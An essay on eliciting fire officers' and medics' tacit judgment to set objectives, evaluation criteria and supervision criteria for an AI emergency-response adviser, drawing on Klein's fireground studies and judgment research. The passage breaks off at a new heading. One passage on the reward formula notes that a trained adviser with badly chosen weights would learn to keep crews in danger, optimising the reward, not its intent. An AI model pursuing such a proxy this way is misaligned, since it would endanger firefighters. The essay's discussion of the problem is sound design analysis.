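# Eliciting tacit expert judgment to specify what AI should do in emergency response

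## What experts know without saying, and what an AI has to be told

Knowledge elicitation means drawing out what experts know through structured methods such as interviews about past cases, observation, or tasks that make the expert choose. Anyone who builds a computer system to advise on skilled work needs some form of it, because the system needs a standard for good decisions, and people who decide well often cannot explain how they do it. Elicitation is hard in emergency response. Fire officers, medics and dispatchers decide within seconds, on partial information, with lives at stake, and they rely heavily on tacit knowledge, which is knowledge a person can use in acting or judging but cannot fully state.

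The psychologist Gary Klein began interviewing fire officers for the US Army in the 1980s. His book *Sources of Power* (1998) describes a lieutenant who led a hose crew into a one-storey house with a fire in the kitchen at the back. The crew sprayed the fire twice, and each time it roared back. When they stepped back to regroup, the lieutenant began to feel that something was wrong. He could not say what, but he ordered everyone out. As soon as they had left, the floor where they had been standing collapsed. The main fire was in a basement that he did not know the house had.

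The lieutenant told the interviewers that he had a sixth sense, but close questioning brought out more ordinary clues. The water had less effect than he expected, the living room was hotter than a small kitchen fire should have made it, and the house was too quiet for a fire giving off that much heat. The fire was in the basement, which explains all three. The hose could not reach it, the heat was rising from below, and the floor muffled the sound. The lieutenant had worked out none of this at the time. He knew only that the fire was not behaving as such fires do, and Klein thinks he found his reasons hard to describe partly because he was reacting to things that were not happening.

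*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) gives an earlier account of what is almost certainly the same fire, but in a different setting. In that account, the fire happened ten years before the telling, and the officer was a captain in charge of one floor of a two-and-a-half-storey house. The floor gave way in the adjoining room, so he escaped through a window. He habitually left the ear flaps of his mask open, which let him feel the heat and notice the quiet. Both versions include the stubborn flames, the heat and the silence, which is some reason to trust those details, though both rely on one man's memory.

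If the incident commander, the officer in charge at the scene, had been working with an AI adviser that could follow the radio traffic, building records and readings from the crew's equipment, and could speak up, should it have advised pulling out? The lieutenant would have said yes without being able to say why. The adviser's designers would have had to decide long before the fire when it should give that advice, and to specify this in words, numbers or examples.

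### Deciding without comparing

The Army paid for the fireground study because it wanted to know what to put in the decision aids it planned to build. In 1985 Klein and colleagues interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23 years' service about 32 incidents, nearly all of them fires. They used an early form of the critical decision method, an interview that goes through one difficult real incident several times. They identified 156 decision points, or moments when the officer could have done something else. They had expected officers under time pressure to compare only two options, which they considered a radical hypothesis, but even this overestimated how much the officers compared options.

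At 127 of the 156 decision points, the officer recognised a familiar type of situation and responded in the usual way. At 18 points, under 12 per cent, he weighed options against each other, and at the remaining 11 he had to invent a course of action. The officers estimated that 132 of the decisions took less than a minute. Many officers did not think they had decided anything, and the interviewers sometimes had to suggest the alternatives.

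The exception was a fire at an oil pumping station, which the researchers counted as three incidents. It burned for a week, and the crews, who came from six small towns, had never seen anything like it. They deliberated at 8 of their 22 decision points, compared with 10 of 134 in all the other incidents. People seem to compare options when they lack the experience to recognise the situation.

Klein's group called the usual pattern "recognition-primed decision making". Klein and MacGregor (1988) describe it in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*. The officer notices cues such as the colour of the smoke, the heat or the age of the building. From these he recognises a type of situation that he has learned from many earlier fires. He then knows which goals he can still achieve, which cues to keep watching, what should happen next, and what action is typical. In the simplest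 case he acts at once. For example, a commander who sees that a laundry-chute fire has spread through the top floor of an apartment building calls a second alarm.

If there is time, he first imagines carrying out the action, which psychologists call mental simulation. One rescue commander arrived at a crashed car with a trapped driver, where standard procedure called for hydraulic cutters. He saw that the roof supports had already sheared, pictured his crew pushing the roof off and lifting the driver out, pictured it again, and gave the order. If the imagined action fails, the officer changes it or moves on to the next most typical one. A commander whose crew were holding a semi-conscious woman on the metalwork of a highway overpass rejected a harness, then a rescue strap, then a different way of using the strap, before choosing a ladder belt. He did this in less than a minute, without comparing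 any of the options with each other.

The woman then slipped through the belt, which is sized to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, and fell into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. Afterwards the commander realized that a plain rope tied to her wrists would have been better. He hadn't thought of it because crews no longer think of rope as rescue equipment. Recognition quickly supplies a workable action, but not necessarily the best one.

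In the basement fire, the lieutenant's expectations were the important part. He had recognised a kitchen fire and expected it to weaken under water, but it did not. Klein and colleagues found only three decision points where such a mismatch prompted the decision. They also explain that a written rule would have been little help, because "If the firefighters are in danger, remove them" is sound advice but useless to anyone who cannot recognise the danger.

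This study's evidence is limited because it relies on officers' recollections, and the same small team did the interviewing and the coding, with no formal check that two coders would agree. However, the interviewers probed first for rules and comparisons and looked for another account only when they found none, so any pressure on the officers would have pushed them towards describing rules and comparisons. The researchers offered their model only as a hypothesis. The more serious limit for an AI is that they studied how officers decide and did not score whether the decisions were right. They did notice one likely fault, a tendency to keep fighting a fire after it would have been wiser to give up the building, and a system that learned by copying officers would learn the same tendency.

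### Kinds of tacit knowledge

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who summed it up in a lecture at Duke University, *The Structure of Tacit-Knowing* (Polanyi, 1964), as "we can know more than we can tell". We can recognise a face among a million without being able to say how. A cyclist stays upright by steering into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed and α is the angle of imbalance. Few cyclists know this formula, and learning it will not teach anyone to ride.

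Polanyi also cited a 1949 experiment by Lazarus and McCleary. They showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but could not pick them out when asked. Polanyi liked the design because the experimenter knows which syllables are followed by a shock, and so can confirm that the subjects have learned something they cannot report.

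An interviewer talking to a fire officer has no such key. Klein's team could connect the heat and the quiet to a cause because the floor's collapse showed where the fire was. Without an outcome like that, an expert's explanation can be sincere but wrong. Klein describes a case from the end of the Gulf War, when the air defence officer of HMS Gloucester shot down an incoming missile that looked like a friendly aircraft on radar. The officer said he had felt it accelerate, but the recording showed no acceleration. An analyst later proposed that the missile seemed fast because it flew lower than the aircraft and so first appeared on the screen farther from the coast. If that is correct, the officer made a good judgment but gave a false reason for it, and a system built on the rule "treat accelerating tracks as hostile" would have missed the missile.

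Experts leave things unsaid for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. One of them, relational tacit knowledge, could be stated but isn't, because someone is keeping a secret or doesn't realize that others need to know. In the 1988 version of the basement fire, for example, the captain had sent his nozzleman outside to rest, which the others didn't know but could have learned from one sentence over the radio. When the captain ordered them out, they shouted that the man was missing, and the captain stayed behind in the burning house.

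Somatic tacit knowledge depends on what a human body can sense and do. At a plastics factory fire, an officer walked out on a roof, found it spongy and ordered his men off. Klein and colleagues say there is no way to describe that feel, and that inexperienced people may find any roof spongy. Because the obstacle is human perception and language, an instrument may get around it. In *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, the physician Stephen Henry gives the example of a patient who cannot say how her rash has changed because she cannot feel her antibody levels, which a machine could record. A sensor that measured how far a roof gives underfoot would provide similar information to the fire crew.

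Collective tacit knowledge comes from belonging to a society and knowing what it accepts. During a gas leak, one of Klein's officers reached an empty house and had to either break in or look for the owners or a key. He decided against forcing his way in, because he knew that people already tend to picture firefighters swinging axes. No manual lists how much damage residents will forgive, or in what sort of emergency. He had absorbed this by living among people like them.

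Collins holds that people can in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but cannot, "as far as we can foresee", do the same with collective knowledge. Henry overstates this by saying they never can. Collins also says that the three kinds usually occur together, so an interviewer who hears "I just knew" cannot tell from that answer which kind of knowledge makes the judgment hard to explain.

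Neither of them settles whether a machine could learn collective knowledge from examples without anyone stating it. There is some evidence that it can learn part of what people leave unsaid. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that in fields from mathematics to humour, models trained directly on people's judgments predict those judgments better than models limited to stated criteria.

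### An objective, and two sets of criteria

The adviser at the basement fire would need an objective, its developers would need criteria for evaluating it, and the people working with it would need criteria for supervising it. Expert judgment could inform all three, but each takes a different form because it has a different user.

Spangher and colleagues compare three ways to give a system the same set of judgments: as raw examples, as text that summarises them, or as a formula. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that a summary cannot carry more information about the judgments than the examples it came from, and that a formula cannot carry more than text, since a formula is itself a kind of text. This would favour examples in every case if they were always plentiful and people could inspect them. Spangher and colleagues had 2.8 million texts, but the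 fireground study had only 32 incidents, and a commander cannot consult even those during a fire.

The adviser would probably be a language model, a program that has learned to write from a very large body of text. Developers can shape what it writes by reinforcement learning. The model gives advice y for a situation x, the advice receives a number called the reward, R(x, y), and training adjusts the model's internal settings θ to make advice with high rewards more likely. The goal is to make the average reward, E[R(x, y)], as large as possible. The reward can come from a program that checks the advice, a model that predicts which advice people prefer, or another language model that grades it.

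An automated judge is a language model that grades answers. It reads the task, the answer and usually a rubric (a list of criteria, often with weights), then returns a score. Its instructions can be very simple. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) tells the judge to consider helpfulness, accuracy, depth and a few other qualities, ignore length, and answer yes or no. Single overall scores mix different qualities together and still vary with length, as *CalibratedRubric* (2026) points out, so developers break the rubric into small parts. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning tasks, requires each criterion to be unambiguous, test one thing, be independent of the others, and allow a verdict of met or unmet, with partial credit. Five different models grade every answer.

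The objective is a statement of what the adviser should bring about and what it should trade for what. People have to agree on it, so it needs words. Training has to rank any piece of advice against any other, so it also needs numbers, and the reward supplies them. A crude reward for the basement fire might be

R = a × (occupants brought out alive) − b × (firefighters hurt) − c × (property lost)

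Interviews can supply the terms of the reward, and Klein and colleagues already coded their incidents by search and rescue, fire control and property conservation. The weights a, b and c are harder to get. The officers rated each incident from 1 to 3 for the risk to the building, neighbouring property, civilians and firefighters, but these ratings measure how much was in danger, not how much of one thing an officer would give up for another. Officers who recognise and act have seldom had to put a number on that trade-off, and most could not supply one from memory. Wrong weights would matter because training increases the reward, not the thing it stands for. If b were too small and c too large, the adviser would learn to keep the crew in the living room with the hose running.

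Evaluation criteria are for whoever tests the adviser, before it goes into service and after each change. They must be precise enough for a stranger or an automated judge to apply to advice that nobody foresaw. "Recognises danger to the crew" is not precise enough, for the same reason that the rule about removing firefighters from danger isn't. The officer's reasoning at the plastics factory fire is a better model because it includes a cue, the change to look for and the time to allow. If water is reaching the seat of a fire, the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. When it did not, the officer concluded that the fire was burning farther inside. A criterion for the basement fire could similarly require that, after two attempts with the hose have failed to weaken the flames, the advice raises the possibility that the main fire is somewhere else.

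Each criterion gets a numerical weight, because missing a hidden fire is worse than giving a vague address. Examples help clarify what the words in the criteria mean, and *Xpertbench* (2026) gives its automated judge experts' own assessments of sample answers for that purpose. The test cases also have to contain the cues, because a criterion about noise can't be applied if the written scenario leaves out how quiet the house was.

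The incident commander and others who work with the adviser during an emergency use supervision criteria to decide when to follow it, question it, overrule it or switch it off. Most fireground decisions take a minute or less, so the criteria must be few and refer to things a person on the spot can perceive. A number helps where an instrument displays it. Examples belong in training, because a word like "spongy" means little to someone who has never stood on a spongy roof.

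What the commander can supervise depends on what the adviser tells him. Klein and colleagues proposed, but did not test, that decision aids that give a commander options will go unused under time pressure or make his decisions worse, while aids that improve his picture of the situation will help. If the adviser warns that the living room is too hot for a kitchen fire, the lieutenant can compare that with what he feels, which he can't do if it only advises him to leave the house. He also has to be able to correct the adviser, since he can hear the room and it may have no microphone there. He could not have given a reason for overruling it, so criteria that required one would have prevented him from doing so.

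## Choosing which decisions and which experts to learn from

Before interviewing anyone, the adviser's designers have to determine, for each decision it will advise on, whether experts make that decision well enough to set the standard. A fire officer may be very good at reading smoke but have little idea how a chemical cloud will drift, and he may make both judgments equally fast.

### When experience produces skill

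Klein came to admire intuition through his work with fire officers, while the psychologist Daniel Kahneman built his career on experiments in which intuition went wrong. They spent several years looking for where they disagreed, and reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) that they agreed most of the time. They treat skilled intuition as the recognition of learned cues, so it depends on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for cues to reliably predict what happens next, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

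A regular environment can still be uncertain. The odds in poker are stable, for example, but a good player loses many hands. Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from their environment. One early twentieth-century physician often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling their tongues. His predictions came true because he did not wash his hands between patients and so infected them himself.

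An expert's confidence is a poor substitute for checking the two conditions. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt certain he could predict how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no value, but he still felt just as certain about each new candidate.

The feedback condition may need to specify the kind of feedback. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled results from 259 judgment tasks, most of them laboratory exercises. People improved with practice, and improved more when they were told how the task worked, but telling them only the outcome made no detectable difference. If the same is true of fires, an officer learns more from the investigation afterwards than from seeing whether the building survived.

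In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) compared occupations. Experienced livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters performed well, whereas stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and court judges did not. Experts tended to perform well on tasks that don't change while they are judging them, concern things more than human behaviour, recur often, divide into parts, and allow some objective check. Nurses and physicians appeared on both lists because they were good at some of their tasks and poor at others. Kahneman and Klein think most professions are mixed in this way, so the designers should assess each decision separately rather than the profession as a whole.

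### Four emergency decisions

Reading a fire meets the conditions fairly well. Heat, smoke and sound follow physical laws, a building probably gives some warning before it collapses, and an officer soon sees whether the water is working. But a fire keeps changing, which counts against it on Shanteau's list, and an officer rarely learns what a different order would have achieved. Officers are also getting less practice. Okoli, Watt and colleagues (2016), in *The role of expertise in dynamic risk assessment*, note that serious fires have become less frequent, so a newly promoted officer may have seen far fewer than the veterans Klein interviewed in 1985.

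Triage means sorting casualties by urgency. Ambulance crews regularly see bleeding and blocked airways in single patients, but they seldom have to sort dozens of people at once. They also hand each casualty on before the outcome is clear. The feedback can also mislead, much as it misled the typhoid doctor. According to *The Ten Second Triage Tool* (Park, Vassallo and colleagues, 2026), existing tools often classify casualties as dead if they are not breathing. A casualty with that label gets no treatment and dies, which seems to confirm the label even if treatment would have worked.

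Dispatchers get plenty of practice setting priorities, but they work from a caller's description and may never hear what happened to the patient. The Swedish study *A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers* recommends linking dispatch, ambulance and hospital records so that researchers can analyse patient outcomes. It also calls for a consensus on the main objective of dispatching. Without one, it is unclear what feedback dispatchers should get.

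A rare chemical release fails the second condition because, although the chemistry is regular, almost no incident commander has seen enough releases to learn the cues. The closest example in Kahneman and Klein is a skyscraper fire with unexpected damage to the heat shielding of the structural supports, which even experienced firefighters had never had a chance to learn about. A veteran may still notice that the incident fits no familiar pattern, an ability Klein regards as a mark of real expertise. The commander then knows to stop relying on habit but still has to work out what to do instead.

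### Formulas against experts

There is a long-standing case against using experts as the standard, even in their own field. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas at forecasting outcomes such as academic success and violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

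*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than clinicians on average, across 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. Formulas did better in 63 studies, clinicians in 8, and 65 showed no difference. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) also found a modest advantage for statistical methods, across 67 studies of mental health practitioners.

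Kahneman and Klein read these results as evidence about weak cues. The tasks were mostly noisy, so the formulas were often wrong too, and no study showed clinicians missing a strong cue that the formula used. People usually find strong cues if they get enough practice and quick feedback. Formulas do better than people with weak cues because they detect them more reliably and use them consistently. They also do better on highly predictable tasks where the main danger is a lapse of attention.

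A formula built only from an expert's own judgments can be more accurate than the expert, because it is more consistent. Judgment researchers call this "bootstrapping". Lewis Goldberg (1970) asked 29 clinicians to decide from 11 personality-test scales whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He estimated how much weight each clinician gave each scale, then used those weights to predict new cases. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on.

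The explanation is that people apply their own rules unevenly and may judge the same case differently on another day. The formula keeps the rule and drops the variation. The lens model, a standard way of analysing judgments, expresses this in an equation, which Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, use to measure the gain:

r = G × Rs × Re + C × √(1 − Rs²) × √(1 − Re²)

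Here r is the correlation between the judgments and the true outcomes. Re measures how well a weighted sum of the cues can predict the outcome. Rs measures how well such a sum can predict the judgments, and so how consistent the judge is. G is the correlation between the predictions of those two sums, so it shows how closely the judge's weights match the weights that best predict the outcome. C covers valid knowledge that a weighted sum misses, such as a cue that matters only in combination with another. Bootstrapping sets Rs to 1, which removes the second term and leaves an accuracy of G × Re. The bootstrapped formula is therefore more accurate than the judge when the judge's inconsistency lowers accuracy more than the extra knowledge raises it.

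In tasks where judges had no chance to learn, Karelaia and Hogarth found average values of 0.70 for G, 0.77 for Rs, 0.72 for Re and 0.09 for C. With these values, the equation gives 0.43 for the judge and 0.50 for the formula.

Bootstrapping seems to help experts less than novices. Across 52 tasks from 35 studies, Kaufmann and Wittmann found that it raised the correlation by an average of 0.07 overall, 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts. The confidence interval for experts ran from −0.07 to 0.10, so experts may not benefit at all. These figures may be too low, because correcting a subset of the tasks for measurement error and similar problems raised the overall gain to 0.23.

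Bootstrapping also preserves an expert's systematic errors. A formula fitted to fire officers' decisions would reproduce their suspected reluctance to give up a building, and would do so more consistently than the officers do.

### Who finds the cues

Defenders of expertise reply that most of these studies gave the judges ready-made cues, as test scores, patient profiles or company accounts. Someone else had already decided what was worth noticing and had measured it. In the basement fire, the hard part was noticing that the fire was quiet for one so hot. Once someone had noticed that, a formula given it as an input might well have predicted the collapse.

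Karelaia and Hogarth offer some support for this reply. In tasks with more than three cues, people's judgments correlated 0.62 with the outcome when they had to work out the cues for themselves, and 0.46 when they were given the cues. Those who worked out the cues weighted them better but applied their weights less consistently. Bootstrapping also had a smaller advantage in such tasks. The comparison is between different studies, so the tasks may have differed in other ways too.

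Research on nurses in neonatal intensive care supports the reply more directly. Kahneman and Klein recount that some nurses could detect dangerous infections in infants before blood tests did, but could not at first say how. Interviews about particular cases revealed cues that were not yet in the nursing or medical literature, including a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults. A statistician who took a list of variables from the textbooks would have missed these cues, and could not have made up for them by weighting the listed variables differently.

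Both sides could be right if people are better than formulas at finding cues but worse at combining them. Dispatch is a good place to try dividing the work this way, as a Swedish trial has done.

### How accurate responders are

*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at two dispatch centres that sometimes had more patients waiting than ambulances free. The patients were adults whom a dispatch nurse had already classed as low priority. When an ambulance became available, software randomly determined whether the dispatcher saw which patient a statistical model rated at highest risk or decided without it. The researchers counted a decision as correct if the ambulance went to the patient with the worst vital signs when crews later measured them, or if the patients tied.

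Over 1,245 decisions, unaided dispatchers were correct 62.5 per cent of the time and aided dispatchers 68.3 per cent. Choosing between two patients at random would be right at least half the time, so unaided dispatchers did not do much better than chance. The task was hard, though, because the nurses had already separated out the obviously urgent cases. The model's benefit is also uncertain, because the odds ratio of 1.28 had a confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.63 and the trial ended before reaching its planned 1,500 decisions.

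The model depended on people to gather its cues. Of its 2,367 input variables, 1,432 were words and word pairs from the notes that dispatch staff typed, and most of the others were callers' answers to questions. The staff decided what to write down, and the model learned from past outcomes how much weight to give it.

For triage, the evidence comes mainly from exercises. Park and colleagues staged a major incident with 37 casualties, most of them actors, and 55 police officers, firefighters and ambulance staff sorted them in eight runs. Some used the standard British tool, which requires measurements such as heart rate and breathing rate. Others used Ten Second Triage, a flowchart that requires none and prompts the responder to stop severe bleeding and open airways. The two were almost equally accurate, at 79.3 per cent for the standard tool and 80.3 per cent for the flowchart, but the flowchart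 took about 10 seconds per casualty, compared with about 31 for the standard tool.

In the runs where each service worked alone in Park and colleagues' study, ambulance crews using the flowchart put 65 of 74 casualties in the right category (88 per cent), compared with 82 of 111 (74 per cent) for police and fire crews. Park and colleagues conclude that responders with and without healthcare training performed similarly, but this difference suggests otherwise. Clinical experience may help people even when they are following a simple protocol, though five runs are too few to settle the matter.

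Other exercises have produced similar figures. First responders in *Factors affecting the accuracy of prehospital triage application and prehospital scene time* triaged 83.6 per cent of casualties correctly, rating 12.6 per cent as too urgent and 3.7 per cent as not urgent enough. *Improving preparedness for mass casualty incidents in hospitals* reports 75.4 per cent accuracy in a hospital exercise. In each exercise, "correct" meant the category that the organisers had expected for that casualty. The figures therefore measure how well people apply a triage scheme, not whether the scheme saves as many lives as possible. An AI that learned from responders' actual triage decisions would also learn their mistakes, so the scheme itself is a better source for the decisions it covers.

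### Sorting the decisions

One decision often contains several kinds of judgment, and the designers should separate them before choosing a method. Under a British fire service rule quoted by Okoli and colleagues, for example, firefighters will take "some" risk to save saveable lives, "a little" risk to save saveable property, and no risk for lives or property already lost. The last part is nearly a protocol, but judging whether someone is still saveable takes perceptual skill, and deciding how much risk counts as "some" is a choice between values.

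The designers should start with decisions that a protocol already settles, such as using a tourniquet for severe bleeding from a limb. They can take the standard from the protocol without asking experts for their intuitions. Experts can still help review the protocol by working through awkward cases and pointing out where the wording is ambiguous or the rule would do harm.

The critical decision method suits learned perceptual judgments, such as whether a floor is about to give way. Where recordings exist, experts can also judge recorded cases whose outcomes the designers know, which lets the designers check those judgments in a way that experts' memories do not allow. If there are many similar cases with measurable outcomes, and conditions are unlikely to change, the designers should fit a model to the outcomes and ask experts mainly which cues to record. Dispatch nearly meets those requirements,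 but structural collapse probably does not, because collapses are rare and buildings differ.

Decisions that trade one value against another need a different method, because feedback cannot correct them. An officer can learn that sending in a crew led to a rescue and an injury, but not whether the rescue was worth the injury. Choice experiments suit these decisions. Participants choose between described cases with different gains and losses, and an analyst infers their priorities from the choices. Interviews beforehand can identify which trade-offs actually come up.

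Some events, such as an unusual chemical release, are too rare for anyone to have learned to handle them from experience, so they call for explicit reasoning. Toxicologists, chemists and people who handled the few past cases can each contribute part of the answer, and simulations can test it. Klein's premortem, which Kahneman and Klein recommend for project teams, is also useful. Team members imagine that their plan has ended in disaster, and each takes two minutes to write down why. Experienced officers can list the signs that an incident no longer fits a familiar pattern. When those signs appear, the AI adviser should tell the commander that the case is unfamiliar and suggest calling a specialist.

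### Choosing the people

To choose experts for studies of perceptual judgment, researchers usually start with reputation. Okoli and colleagues chose 16 fire officers, 6 in Britain and 10 in Nigeria, by rank and by asking their peers. All had commanded crews at real fires, and they averaged 18.5 years' experience. Colleagues can have good grounds for nominating someone, for instance that a fire would have spread less if a certain captain had been there. But people can also gain a reputation through confidence or impressive explanations. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler list superior performance that a person can reproduce as one element of expertise, and warn against taking a style of reasoning as the standard.

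Qualifications are also an unreliable guide to which experts to learn from. *A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers* found that dispatchers working alone agreed with the ambulance crew's later assessment more often than dispatchers supported by a registered nurse. Those working alone also missed fewer of the most urgent cases, although those with a nurse's support were better at recognizing when a case was less urgent. The study had no data on the symptoms callers reported, so the nurses may have helped with harder calls, but the results still give no reason to assume that the more qualified person is the better model for this task.

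It is sounder to start with peer nominations and then test the nominees on the decision in question. Each nominee would judge recorded cases with known outcomes, then judge a few of them again later to measure consistency. The designers should also ask how many such incidents each person has handled recently, and how often they found out what had really been going on. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, use a related test to choose experts for evaluating AI. Candidates work through ambiguous cases and cases that already have scores, and the selectors assess how thorough and disciplined their reasoning is. That suits people who will write criteria, but it could exclude someone like the lieutenant, who was right and could not say why, so accuracy should count for more than explanation when the skill is perceptual.

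An accuracy test cannot show who should settle a choice between values. Goldfarb and colleagues build panels of experts with different viewpoints. When the panelists still disagree deeply, the question goes to a larger group of experts, who vote if they cannot agree. This is a workable way to label AI answers about the news, but in triage, where medics disagree about priorities, it would turn the preference of a professional majority into a rule for everyone else.

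Responders should have a say because they know what the options involve and some of them bear the risk. People who may need rescuing should also have a say, including those who would wait longer under a rule, such as residents far from an ambulance station. The public authority responsible for the service should make the final decision and publish it.

These choices can be hard to spot in a technical project. The model in the Swedish dispatch trial combined four predictions into one risk score. It gave a weight of 4 to an abnormal first assessment by the ambulance crew, 2 to transport with lights and sirens, 1 to treatment by the crew, and 1 to a combined category of hospital admission within 72 hours or death within 30 days. Spangler and colleagues chose these weights for a sensible technical reason, to make the score behave like an established clinical one. But the weights also help determine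 which patient waits, so patients and the health authority should see them before a service adopts the model.

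## Interviewing experts about real incidents

The designers of an AI adviser can use the critical decision method to learn how a fire officer judges whether a floor will hold. They ask him about one incident that he commanded, because people can often describe what they saw and did on a particular night even when they cannot explain how they judge fires in general. If the designers asked him directly how he judges floors, he would probably repeat the manual or say that it comes with experience.

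### Four passes through one incident

Brown, Power and Gore (2024), in *Cognitive Task Analysis*, divide the interview into four passes. It starts with choosing an incident in which the expert personally made the decisions and affected the outcome. Klein and MacGregor looked for incidents in which a less experienced person might have failed. They preferred incidents from the previous three months, though officers seemed to remember serious ones clearly even after a year or more. They also welcomed mistakes, as good evidence of how people use what they know. The expert then tells the story from start to finish, and the interviewer interrupts as little as possible.

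Klein and MacGregor reproduce one account from a chief who was called to a burning tanker truck on a highway ramp during the morning rush hour. He had never dealt with a tanker fire. The dispatcher had given the wrong location, but the chief saw a column of black smoke and drove towards it. He found the truck on its side in flames, people abandoning their cars, and a second tanker about fifty feet away.

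In the second pass, the interviewer retells the story from notes and asks the expert to correct it. Together they draw a timeline and mark the decision points. In a study of emergency commanders that Brown and colleagues describe, the interviewer asked them to imagine a Hollywood film of the incident and list its key scenes. The order and spacing of events matter more than the clock time. In the tanker timeline, within about thirty seconds of arriving, the chief had sized up the fire, helped move the injured driver away and learned from him that the truck held a full load of jet fuel. He then radioed to correct the address, call a rescue unit, have the police stop traffic and ask for a unit that could spray foam.

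The third pass takes most of the effort. The interviewer goes through the timeline again and asks prepared questions at each decision point. *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues* asked fire officers in Britain and Nigeria what they were "seeing, hearing or smelling" that helped them form a plan, and whether they were "reminded of any previous incident(s)". It also asked about their goals, other options, and the single most important piece of information. Memories of earlier incidents can explain orders that otherwise seem arbitrary. One of Klein's commanders had a crowd moved back because he remembered a billboard crashing into the street after its supports burned through.

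The tanker account contains a good example of the cues these questions are meant to find. The chief saw that the tank had ruptured along its length, and said he "breathed a sigh of relief" because an explosion was less likely than if the tank had split in half. An adviser told only that a full fuel tanker was burning would have missed this cue.

The interviewer also looks for moments when the expert's understanding changed. Klein and MacGregor distinguish new information that makes a goal more specific from information that makes the expert replace it. *Decision making strategies used by experts* (Okoli, Weller and colleagues, 2013) describes such a change at an oil storage fire. The officer asked for 15 more pumps and attacked the fire from outside, expecting the extra crews to bring it under control. They arrived, but the fire kept growing. Petrol was burning at its centre, water could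 not put it out, and the run-off was polluting nearby watercourses, so he switched to foam. The failed expectation may be the most useful part of this record for an AI adviser, because it shows what should make the adviser give up its first assessment of a fire.

The last pass consists of "what if" questions, such as the standard "How might a less experienced officer have behaved differently?" In another study that Brown and colleagues describe, hospital consultants also had to say what they would do differently with hindsight and what advice they would give a colleague in the same position. The adviser's designers should add questions that change one cue at a time. What would the chief have done if the tank had split in half, or if the second tanker had been a hundred yards away? His answers would show roughly at what point his decision would change, which can't be learned from his account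 of a single fire.

The method works least well for decisions that officers made by recognition, which are the ones the designers most need to understand. Klein and MacGregor found it particularly hard to draw out the cues behind these decisions, and easier when the officer had had time to deliberate. Brown and colleagues say the researcher's role is only to understand how the expert chose, not to judge whether he chose well. That is reasonable for research on thinking, but anyone setting a standard for an AI also has to judge the choice. The designers should therefore compare each account with the fire investigation report and ask a second officer whether the decision was sound.

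### A version for people who are not psychologists

The critical decision method takes practice. A beginner may accept a dull incident, lose track of the timeline or ask about cues at the wrong moment. In the 1990s the US Navy wanted a method that its own instructors and course designers could use. Laura Militello, who had learned the critical decision method at Klein's company, led a team that spent two and a half years producing a simpler set of interviews called applied cognitive task analysis. Militello (2026) recounts the work in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*. The set has three parts, and interviewers can use any of them alone.

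The task diagram gives an outsider a quick overview of the job. The expert breaks a task into three to six steps and says which require difficult thinking. The interviewer draws the steps on a whiteboard and circles the hard ones. This takes 20 minutes or less. A dispatcher might name as hard the step where she decides whether a caller's "funny turn" is a faint or a cardiac arrest, but not the step where she confirms the address. The designers would then spend their remaining interview time on the circled step.

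The knowledge audit collects short examples of expertise, so the interviewer does not have to find one rich incident that covers everything. Its questions are based on a list of things experts tend to do well, such as predicting what will happen next, noticing anomalies, improvising, and recognising when equipment is misleading them. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) provides ready-made questions. In one, the interviewer asks whether the expert can remember predicting something that others did not, then follows up with "Were you right?" The follow-up is useful to anyone building an AI because people remember their successful hunches more easily than their failed ones.

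Hoffman also gives an example of what such interviews can reveal. A weather forecaster predicted when fog would lift by counting how many floors of the city-centre buildings she could see. If the tenth floor was still hidden at ten in the morning, she expected aircraft to stay on the ground until after lunch. No official procedure would include this rule, but anyone who could see the buildings could test it against airport records.

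In the simulation interview, the expert works through an incident supplied by the interviewer, either on paper or in a simulator. He then names the main events and explains for each one what he thought was happening, which cues told him so, and what mistakes a less experienced person might make. Since every expert faces the same incident, the designers can compare their answers directly, which they could not do if each officer recalled a different fire. The designers also know what was really happening in the scenario. But experts can notice only the cues that the scenario includes. When Militello tested training in the use of tourniquets, the manikins did not bleed, so some of the key cues were missing. The errors were also so obvious that nearly everyone corrected them, trained or not.

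The adviser's designers could start with a task diagram to find the hard decisions, then use a knowledge audit and critical decision interviews to find the cues, and finally use simulation interviews to check whether other officers respond to those cues. Militello does not prescribe an order, but this one would let the designers include cues in the scenarios that officers had reported from real fires.

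### What fire officers reported

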